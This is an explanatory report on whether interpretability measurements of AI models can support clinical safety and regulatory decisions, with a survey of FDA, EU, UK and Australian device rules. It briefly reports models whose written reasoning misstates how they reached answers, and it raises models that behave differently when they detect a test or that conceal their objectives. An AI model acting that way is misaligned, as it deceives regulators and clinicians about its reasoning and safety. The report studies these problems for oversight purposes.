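# Internal Measurements of AI Models as Evidence for Clinical Safety and Regulatory Compliance

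## Internal measurements of AI models and the decisions they might inform

An internal measurement of an AI model is a number computed from the model's weights, activations or gradients, rather than from its outputs alone. Researchers in the field of interpretability developed such measurements to study how neural networks work. In medicine, they could now also serve as evidence. A developer might show a regulator that a model's internal state separates emergencies from routine cases, or a hospital might watch that state for changes after it installs a new scanner. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that methods for explaining models could enter legislative procedures. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that many studies assume that understanding a model's workings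 makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes each result through a simple function. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write this as σ(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the table of weights, b the biases and σ the function. A common choice for σ, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every patient. The lists that the layers produce, called activations, differ from one input to the next.

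Take a toy network that reads a pain score and the number of days the pain has lasted. Its one hidden layer has two units:

- Unit 1 computes pain − 2 × days.
- Unit 2 computes −pain + days + 1.

The network applies ReLU, which turns negative values into 0, and then outputs 2 × unit 1 − unit 2. A positive output means "urgent". Patient A has a pain score of 3 after one day. Unit 1 gives 1 and unit 2 gives −1, which becomes 0, so the output is 2 and the case is classified as urgent. Patient B has a pain score of 1 after one day. The activations are now 0 and 1, so the output is −1 and the case is classified as routine. The weights were the same in both runs, while the activations changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

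A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. For patient A, the gradient is 2 for pain and −4 for days.

A language model has the same parts, but many more of them. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to the numbers in that list. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token in each, so a single token produces about 100,000 activations. Nobody can read these directly, so every method described below summarizes them.

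### Computing the measurements

**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "this case is an emergency", from activations. The researcher collects labelled cases, runs each one through the unchanged model and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then uses a statistical method, usually logistic regression, to find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the label, and tests it on new cases. In the toy network, a probe with weights 1 and −1 gives patient A a score of 1 and patient B a score of −1. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used probes to test whether the activations of 22 models reflect how well research supports a clinical claim. He saved the activations at each claim's final token in every layer, fitted the probes on one set of claims,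 chose the best layer on a second and reported results on a third.

A probe's accuracy can depend on the token where it is applied. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that probes read emergency status from a Qwen model almost perfectly at the case description, but no better than chance at the token where the model commits to an answer. A probe score is therefore close to meaningless without the layer and token position. Even a good score shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

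**Feature attribution** methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which gives the scores of 2 and −4 above for patient A. On an X-ray, the same calculation gives one number per pixel, and plotting those numbers produces a saliency map. Some popular attribution methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, alters the input many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. LIME scores are therefore not internal measurements under the definition at the start of this section, though files on "explainability" often mix them with scores that are.

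**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network trained on the activations of the model being studied. Its encoder converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds h by adding up fixed directions from a learned dictionary D, each multiplied by its entry in z, so that h ≈ Dz. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries in z, and the second penalty pushes entries towards zero. Researchers then look at which texts make a given entry large and label it accordingly, for example "chest pain". Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained one on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B with 16,384 entries, of which 3,695 differed significantly between dangerous and harmless cases. An average of 1,455 entries were active per token, far more than the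 32 to 150 that Barez and colleagues give as the usual range for a common design that fixes the number in advance.

In a **steering test**, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs and observes the output. The researcher usually takes the average activations for one group of cases, subtracts the average for another, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the model's activations. In the toy network, subtracting patient B's activations from patient A's gives (1, −1). Adding this difference to patient B's activations (0, 1) gives (1, 0), and the output changes from −1 to 2, so the network now classifies a routine case as urgent. The researcher reports how many outputs changed, ideally alongside the number changed by a random direction of the same size. Because the researcher intervenes on the activations, a steering test can give evidence about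 what causes the output, which a probe alone cannot.

**Representation geometry.** Instead of reading one property, these measures describe how a whole set of cases lies in the space of activations. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, took brain scans of 95 tumour patients in Nigeria, added seven kinds of simulated scanner fault, and compared the activations of five models before and after. They stacked the activations for the clean scans as rows of a table X and those for the spoiled scans as a table Y, both with column averages removed. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

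CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value near 1 means the scans kept their positions relative to one another, and a low value means the fault rearranged them.

The other measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the cases spread over. It converts the spread in each direction (the singular values) into shares p that add up to 1, then takes exp(−Σ p log p), which is 2 for two equal shares and 1 for a single share. In many conditions CKA fell sharply while RankMe hardly moved, so a reviewer shown only RankMe would have missed the change.

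Yeh and Yang represent a neural network with uncertain weights as a graph in which each link has the size |weight × activation|. They keep the strongest links that still connect the whole graph and record how much those links vary when they resample the weights. They use this variation to test whether new inputs differ from the training data.

### A model's written explanation is an output

A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, often step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text is part of the model's output, not an internal measurement. The model generates it the same way as the answer, one token at a time, and it may or may not match the computation. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could display the actual rule it had applied, but a language model has no such rule to display.

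Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collect cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match its computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one. Researchers who traced its activations found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. In other tests, experimenters planted an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about a quarter of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. Barez, Wu and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,000 recent studies that used chains of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 made a central claim that depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model worked.

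In the study of evidence strength, Tayebi Arasteh's probes recovered the grade of a clinical claim moderately well from every model, but the grades that the same models wrote when asked were no better than chance. Much of what the probes picked up was wording, so this does not prove that the models have a hidden understanding of evidence strength. Written explanations are still worth examining. A reviewer can change a detail of the case and check whether the explanation changes with it, but this check belongs with the other tests of outputs.

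### Three kinds of evidence about one triage assistant

An AI assistant could read messages from patients and flag the patients who need urgent care. Basu and colleagues studied nearly this situation with 400 cases. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged 144 of the 400 to contain a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination.

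Internal evidence consists of internal measurements offered to support a claim about the system. The main example in this study is a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, which separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly.

Behavioural evidence comes from testing a system's outputs through benchmarks, simulated patients and expert review of answers. Here the researchers gave Qwen each case, searched its free-text reply for words that signal urgency, and found that it flagged 65 of the 144 hazards.

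Outcome evidence concerns what happens to patients, or to care, when people use the system. The study has none, because no patient's treatment depended on the replies. For a triage assistant, outcome evidence would show whether patients with real emergencies reach a doctor sooner and come to less harm, and how many others make a needless trip to hospital. Some other products have outcome evidence. Barbosa and colleagues cite a hospital in China where language models used in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease improved accuracy by 6% and shortened assessments by 37 minutes on average. Those are outcomes for care, and they don't show that patients did better.

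Whether a measurement counts as internal or behavioural evidence depends on what the product is. Basu and colleagues suggest that a probe could run beside the model as an independent alarm and send doubtful cases to a human. If a company sold the model and probe together, the alarm would be one of the product's outputs, and its hit rate would be behavioural evidence.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

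The counts for Qwen's replies fit in a small table.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 79 | 216 | 295 |
| Total | 144 | 256 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the system flags, which here is 65 of 144, or 45%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, which is 216 of 256, or 84%. Neither means much without the other, since a system that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

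These figures also depend on the scoring method and the mix of cases. Basu and colleagues found that their word search had missed replies that urged action in the third person ("contact the patient's healthcare provider"), and a refined search raised sensitivity from 45% to 73%. Only 12 of the 200 real messages contained a hazard. Qwen flagged 21 messages, and 3 of those were real hazards.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from yes-or-no decisions, but a probe produces a score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises scores without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores three hazards at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless cases at 0.5 and 0.1. The hazard scores higher in five of the six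 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The probe on Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% sensitivity of the model's replies from the probe's 98% AUROC and report a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points. Researchers do study this gap, which is the difference between what can be read from a model's activations and what its output shows. But the subtraction mixes two different measures, because sensitivity describes performance at one cut-off and AUROC summarizes it across all cut-offs. A fair comparison would set the probe's cut-off so that it left 84% of harmless cases unflagged, as the replies did, and then count the hazards it caught. The probe's AUROC is high enough that it would very probably still catch more hazards than the replies, but the two published figures aren't enough to calculate how many more.

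### The decisions at stake

Four decisions might draw on evidence of this kind, and different people take them.

Regulators and the bodies they designate authorise products for sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark, which the manufacturer applies. For most higher-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product first.

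Hospitals or health systems decide whether to adopt an authorised product, usually through a purchasing committee advised by clinicians and safety staff. Their question is narrower than the regulator's because they know their own patients and equipment. A hospital with old scanners, for example, has good reason to care about results like those of Mielcarz and colleagues.

The manufacturer and the hospital share responsibility for monitoring the product, and the regulator receives reports of serious problems. To withdraw the product, the manufacturer can recall it, the regulator can order it off the market, or the hospital can switch it off.

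The parties making these decisions differ in their access to the model as well as in their responsibilities. Anyone can test a model's outputs, but internal measurements require its activations, which Barez and colleagues note are often unavailable once a model is in use. A hospital that reaches a model over the internet cannot fit its own probe and has to rely on the vendor's figures, as does a developer who has built a product on another company's closed model. The survey lists early detection among the appropriate uses of probes, and evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate ones. On that view, probes are better suited to monitoring than to authorisation.

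The question is whether an internal measurement gives the decision-maker good reason to judge a particular version of a product safer, or less safe, in a stated context of use than the behavioural and outcome evidence alone would suggest. The context of use covers the product's purpose, patients and setting, and the decision it informs. Whether the measurement helps to satisfy a legal rule is a separate question. For example, a saliency map might meet a transparency requirement but have no bearing on whether patients come to harm.

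Even if internal measurements can provide evidence of clinical safety, a regulator would still have to decide whether to require them, accept them as supporting evidence, or ignore them. Requiring them would exclude any product that lacks them, however well it performs with patients, and would most affect products built on closed models. Accepting them as supporting evidence would let developers choose whether to submit them, but reviewers would need a standard for how much weight to give them. Ignoring them is the simplest policy, but it risks missing warnings that output tests cannot give, for instance when a model behaves differently because it detects signs of a test.

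Current rules come closest to accepting internal measurements as evidence. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), the EU's AI Act and the FDA both call for transparency without naming a method. Basu and colleagues want a stricter, conditional approach in which regulators ask for proof that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. A regulator could also give a developer no credit for a reassuring probe result but require the developer to respond to an alarming one.

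## What medical regulators ask for now

No medical device law in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Australia requires a developer to submit an internal measurement as proof that a product is safe. A developer can usually add one to a submission, but no regulator has promised to give it weight. A European draft rule for factories that make medicines comes closest to requiring internal measurements, but a manufacturer could comply without examining the inside of the model.

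Regulators and commentators use "transparency" and "explainability" for two different duties, which makes the duties harder to tell apart. Developers owe users enough information to interpret an output and judge when not to trust it, and they owe the regulator evidence that the device is safe and does what they claim. A saliency map next to an X-ray serves the first duty, while a probe result in a confidential file, which users would not see, could serve only the second.

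### United States: the rules in force

FDA authorises higher-risk devices when there is reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. For the most common route, 510(k), the developer instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 860.7, a manufacturer may submit any form of evidence on safety and effectiveness, but FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The evidence that qualifies is mostly clinical: controlled trials, weaker kinds of study, well-documented case histories, and experience with a device already in use. For safety, FDA may also require non-clinical investigations such as laboratory studies. A probe result would have to be submitted as non-clinical evidence, and it would be unlikely to replace data on how the device performs.

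Whether a user can understand the basis for software's recommendations can affect whether the software is regulated as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes certain clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals, from device regulation. FDA updated its non-binding guidance on this statutory exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, the guidance is based partly on whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

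An internal measurement probably doesn't help much with independent review. If a tool recommends a blood thinner and reports that its most active features were "irregular heartbeat" and "age over 75", the clinician learns something about the model, but still needs the patient's data and the supporting guideline or studies to check the recommendation. The exclusion also doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, where saliency maps are most common, or software that advises patients directly. A triage assistant that tells patients whether to go to hospital would not qualify, however well its developer explained the model.

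FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January, is the closest document to a checklist for AI submissions. It covers what a developer should put in a marketing submission and how to manage risk over the life of the device. FDA still marks it "Not for implementation", and its recommendations would be nonbinding even in final form. FDA put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda, for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

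DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reads the draft as treating transparency and explainability as important factors in "demonstrating and ensuring safety and effectiveness". FDA wants people other than the end user to understand the device's architecture and logic, and how to interpret its outputs. A reviewer can learn what the developer built from a description of the architecture and logic, but still needs test results to know whether the device is safe and effective. A developer could reasonably add an internal measurement to that description, but nothing in DLA Piper's account suggests that FDA expects one.

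### The discussion paper on generative AI

FDA's most recent thinking is in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. FDA released the paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. FDA states on the paper's web page that it is not draft or final guidance, does not set out what evidence the agency expects in future submissions, and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. The paper therefore sets no requirements for developers, but it is still the best indication of where the agency is heading.

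Formal rules may take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance until years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual authorisations. For example, it began accepting manufacturers' plans for future device changes in 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans. A developer who wants FDA to consider a new kind of evidence might therefore do better to raise it in a meeting about a specific product than to wait for guidance.

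Generative products have little regulatory precedent so far. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, points to a possible exception, a product from the company UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model for conversation, but a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The two statements may be compatible, because an earlier FDA background paper reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and FDA may not consider a conversational layer integral.

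#### Why opacity leads FDA to test outputs

FDA does discuss how nobody can fully see how these models work. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), quotes the paper's summary of two recent studies, which concluded that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device frameworks to evaluate effectively. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists limited transparency into underlying models among the risks FDA identifies, along with invented answers, unclear boundaries of use and declining performance.

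FDA has responded to this opacity by comparing generative AI to doctors rather than by asking for better internal measurements. Medical schools and licensing boards cannot inspect a doctor's reasoning directly or test every case the doctor might meet, so they set examinations, supervise practice and reassess from time to time. The two studies recommend regulating generative AI in a similar way, and FDA is considering a version that it calls competency-based evaluation.

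The analogy is imperfect because an examiner can assume that a doctor who answers a hundred varied questions well will handle the next one in a broadly human way, but no one has justified that assumption for language models. A model may pass an exam and then fail when someone rewords a question. FDA would deal with this by testing more outputs, including answers to reworded questions. A supporter of internal evidence would add that if two models get the same exam score, how each reached its answers might help predict which will fail on new cases, though this is still a hypothesis.

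#### How risk would set the amount of evidence

The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

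FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Products for patients may also count as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. FDA would therefore place a triage assistant that tells patients where to seek care near the highest level of risk. It would count sending patients to hospital unnecessarily as an error, as well as failing to send those who need to go, since both do harm.

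An internal measurement can't change a product's position on this grid, because the axes depend on what the product does and what happens when it is wrong. The position would determine how much evidence the developer needs, though FDA hasn't said how much for each region. Covington notes that it is also unclear how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices.

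#### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

Evaluation before sale would have two stages. The first, benchmarking, tests the device on large sets of cases without involving patients. FDA proposes ten elements, and developers would select the ones relevant to their product. Innolitics reproduces the list, which is paraphrased below.

| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Time taken to escalate as a case develops, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much |
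| Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, emotional manipulation, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, missed diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
| Working with numbers | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
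| Communication | Suitable reading level, empathy, coercive wording, encouraging over-reliance |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Acting as an agent | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

A tester could examine all ten using only the device's inputs and outputs. None calls for weights, activations or gradients.

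In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, the hazards flagged in Qwen's replies would count towards the score for "recognising danger", but the probe's AUROC would not. If a probe were built into the product as an alarm, only the extra hazards it caught would add to the score, and FDA would not need to accept a new kind of evidence.

Internal measurements might help most with calibration. A device can sound certain when its activations contain signs of uncertainty, and a probe for those signs could help a developer find cases worth testing. However, the failure on FDA's list is the overconfident statement, not the signs of uncertainty in the activations.

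The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks the device under realistic conditions. FDA describes five approaches:

- running it on records of real patients
- "shadow deployment", where it works on live cases but staff don't see its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

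When a question has no single right answer, the standard could be the consensus of a clinician panel, or what a median clinician would do. Only a prospective study is likely to produce outcome evidence, and not every product would need one. The other four mostly give behavioural evidence under increasingly realistic conditions.

Developers would have to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and the experts who score the answers would have to be independent of both the device's sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees most of this as ordinary device verification and validation under new names. Lenz adds that pass marks should follow from the requirements that designers set for the product, and that FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. This gap in guidance would be wider for an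 internal measurement. A developer can argue that a triage tool should catch as many emergencies as a good nurse does, but no comparable standard exists for how well a probe should separate cases.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate those tools too. A monitor that reads activations could fit this description. This is the clearest place in the paper where internal measurements could be used, although FDA doesn't make the connection. Lenz doubts that FDA will accept more uncertainty before sale. Existing FDA guidance already allows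 data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, and in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

#### Master files for foundation models

Many medical products are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company has trained. FDA would evaluate the finished product, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A probe result from the foundation model may not hold once a developer has added instructions, retrieved documents and further training, so a developer who wanted to rely on that result would have to repeat the measurement on the version that patients or clinicians will use.

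That developer may have no access to the activations. FDA has proposed a Foundation Model Device Master File to address the wider lack of information. The company that trained the model could voluntarily file confidential information with FDA. Device makers could then refer to the file with that company's permission, and FDA's reviewers could read it without the device makers seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company.

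According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, supported uses, known limitations, failure modes, health benchmarks, subgroup results, safety guardrails, update commitments, and whether audit logs are available. Architecture is the only item that directly describes the inside of the model, and an architecture diagram isn't a measurement. The other items describe the model's history, its behaviour, or how the company manages it.

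A master file would nevertheless be a sensible place for internal measurements of a closed model, since the model's developer can compute them and the file would keep its secrets confidential. But the file would not authorise any product, so the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The developer also has little reason to take part. FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer that found something alarming in its model's activations would have even less reason to disclose it.

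#### What the comments asked for

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid as a tool for managing risk, but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on it. It objects to the idea of "competency" on the grounds that it implies a general human-like ability. It recommends that FDA test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and identify where the system is and isn't reliable.

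Under that approach, a developer could offer an internal measurement to help identify where the system is unreliable, but only if the measurement tracked real errors on the task. A general finding that a model "represents medical knowledge" would not count as evidence. I think the Chamber is right about this, whatever one thinks of its commercial interests.

 

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is stronger for a company that trained its own model than for a small firm building on a closed one.

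### European Union: the AI Act and the device rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Four of its duties bear on internal measurements:

- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation, including the system's general logic, main design choices, architecture and test results.
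- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

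Articles 13 and 14 concern users. A saliency map might help a hospital interpret an output, but so could a LIME score, a well-tested confidence figure or clear instructions, none of which has to come from inside the model. Article 15 concerns performance, which a provider shows by testing outputs. An internal measurement could support a claim of robustness, for example by showing that a scanner fault rearranges a model's activations, as Mielcarz and colleagues did with brain scans, but it could not supply the accuracy figures. A provider may include internal measurements in the technical documentation but doesn't have to.

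Annex VII of the Act provides one way to examine a model's internals. A notified body can request access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, if it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and they have proved insufficient. Article 43 extends this power to medical devices. The provider must give access but does not have to measure anything, and the assessor would need the skills to learn something from the weights.

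Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had separate duties. They must tell firms that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, and provide basic facts such as the architecture and number of parameters. This resembles FDA's master file, except that disclosure is compulsory and the information goes to the firms themselves. The required information doesn't include activations or the means to compute them.

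The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applied the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. In its December 2025 revision of the device rules, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply directly. Manufacturers should therefore check the current consolidated text before building a submission around particular articles.

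The Medical Device Regulation already applies. Manufacturers must show that software performs reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose, verify and validate it, and support its safety and performance with a clinical evaluation. Diagnostic tests fall under a separate regulation with its own three-part evidence requirement. Neither regulation requires internal measurements. The AI Act lets manufacturers combine its required documents with those for the device regulations in one technical file. A notified body may therefore read an explanation meant for users alongside the clinical evidence, but it should assess the two separately.

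### The draft rule for medicine factories

Draft Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) comes closer than any other draft to requiring internal measurements. It covers AI used in making medicines, such as a camera system that rejects damaged vials, and does not apply to medical devices. The European Commission published the draft for consultation in July 2025. It was not binding, but inspectors would apply an adopted version when they check factories.

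The draft's explainability section covers models whose decisions directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. During testing, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as rejecting a vial. Where applicable, the manufacturer should use feature attribution, for which the draft names LIME and the related method SHAP, or visual tools such as heat maps. Staff should review the recorded features before approving the test results, to check that the model relies on appropriate features.

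This duty to produce evidence goes well beyond explaining outputs to users. Regulators have good reason to ask for the evidence, because a system can pass a test for the wrong reason. For example, a camera system might reject every damaged vial in the test set because the damaged ones were all photographed under a brighter lamp. Its accuracy would look perfect, but a heat map might show it responding to the background.

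The draft of Annex 22 still does not specifically require internal measurements. The general version of SHAP, like LIME, needs no access to the model's internals, although some faster versions use them. The draft also limits these critical uses to models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes language models from them. A medical device developer could borrow the reasoning, but couldn't cite Annex 22 as a precedent for probing a language model.

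### United Kingdom and Australia

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations that do not require measuring a model's internals. The agency has explored explainability in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work through regulatory problems with its staff. One pilot product, Stratify from Lenus Health, predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease, and the pilot examined how to explain these predictions to the clinicians who use it. The Airlock does not authorise products, and its reports create no legal duties, though they may influence later guidance. NHS organisations apply their own clinical safety standards in addition to the device rules.

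The MHRA, FDA and Health Canada also published voluntary joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in 2024. They define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its logic "when available", so a developer who can't explain a neural network's logic can still follow the principles. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

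Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) first considers a product's purpose when deciding whether it is a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. If a company adapts the same model and supplies it to diagnose or treat patients, the product can be a device, and the company must hold evidence that it meets legally binding principles for safety and performance. The company can choose suitable evidence, which could include an internal measurement. But the company that gave the model its medical purpose is responsible for this evidence, and it may not have access to the model's activations.

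## The arguments for and against counting internal evidence

Developers may submit internal measurements, but regulators may disregard them, so people still debate how much this evidence should count. Most critics and supporters agree that looking inside a model can be useful but can't replace clinical testing. They disagree about whether a regulator should refuse a product because nobody can explain how it works, and about how much a reassuring internal result should add to good test results.

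### Internal evidence as a condition of use

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about how a model works is relevant to whether people should use it, but consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition.

Konrad and colleagues base this partly on how uneven models' abilities are. In one field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on a complex management problem beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants working without it. A licence should therefore cover a specific use, and a general finding about a model cannot establish whether that use is acceptable. Like FDA, they compare this to the licensing of doctors, and they stress that a surgeon can lose that licence if things go wrong.

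On this view, internal evidence is unnecessary when someone can check the outputs independently. It is also insufficient, because a system that researchers fully understand may still be unfit for use if nobody monitors it or takes responsibility for its errors. Konrad and colleagues would instead make authorisation depend on six conditions. Each condition scores 1 if it is present and adequately documented, and 0 otherwise. An imaginary triage assistant might score as follows.

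| Condition | What a reviewer would look for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real queries mostly fall within the declared use | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs, by formal proof, observation or institutional review | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures and drift after release | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible for the deployment | 1 |
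| Contestability | The people affected can get reasons and appeal | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | The vendor has set triggers and procedures for withdrawal in advance | 1 |

The lowest score decides. For a deployment d with scores v₁ to v₆, "verification coverage" is

VC_min(d) = min vᵢ(d).

Here min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) = 0, so the regulator would withhold authorisation until the vendor had a proper monitoring plan. An average would give about 0.83 and hide the failed condition. A near-perfect probe result would leave the score at 0, because none of the six conditions requires one. The probe could help only as a way to meet one of those conditions, for example by checking live messages as part of a valid monitoring plan.

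This rule, applied strictly, would keep most of today's products off the market. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release, and Konrad and colleagues say this gap would block authorisation. None of the six scores measures how well a product performs, so an assistant that missed half of all emergencies could still score 1 on every condition if its vendor had documented how to check, monitor and withdraw it. Konrad and colleagues recognise that a pass only permits a regulator to consider the product. The regulator would still need behavioural and outcome evidence to decide.

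The position of Konrad and colleagues is weakest on models that might conceal their objectives. They agree that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect concealment, and that internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They reject it as a universal requirement because understanding a problem doesn't mean being able to correct it, citing the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues. But a regulator doesn't have to correct a dangerous product to refuse it. If internal evidence were the only way to detect a serious hazard, their own rule about the weakest condition would suggest making that check a condition too, at least for products that could have the hazard. Whether any medical products belong in that group depends on how far regulators can trust tests of outputs.

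### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

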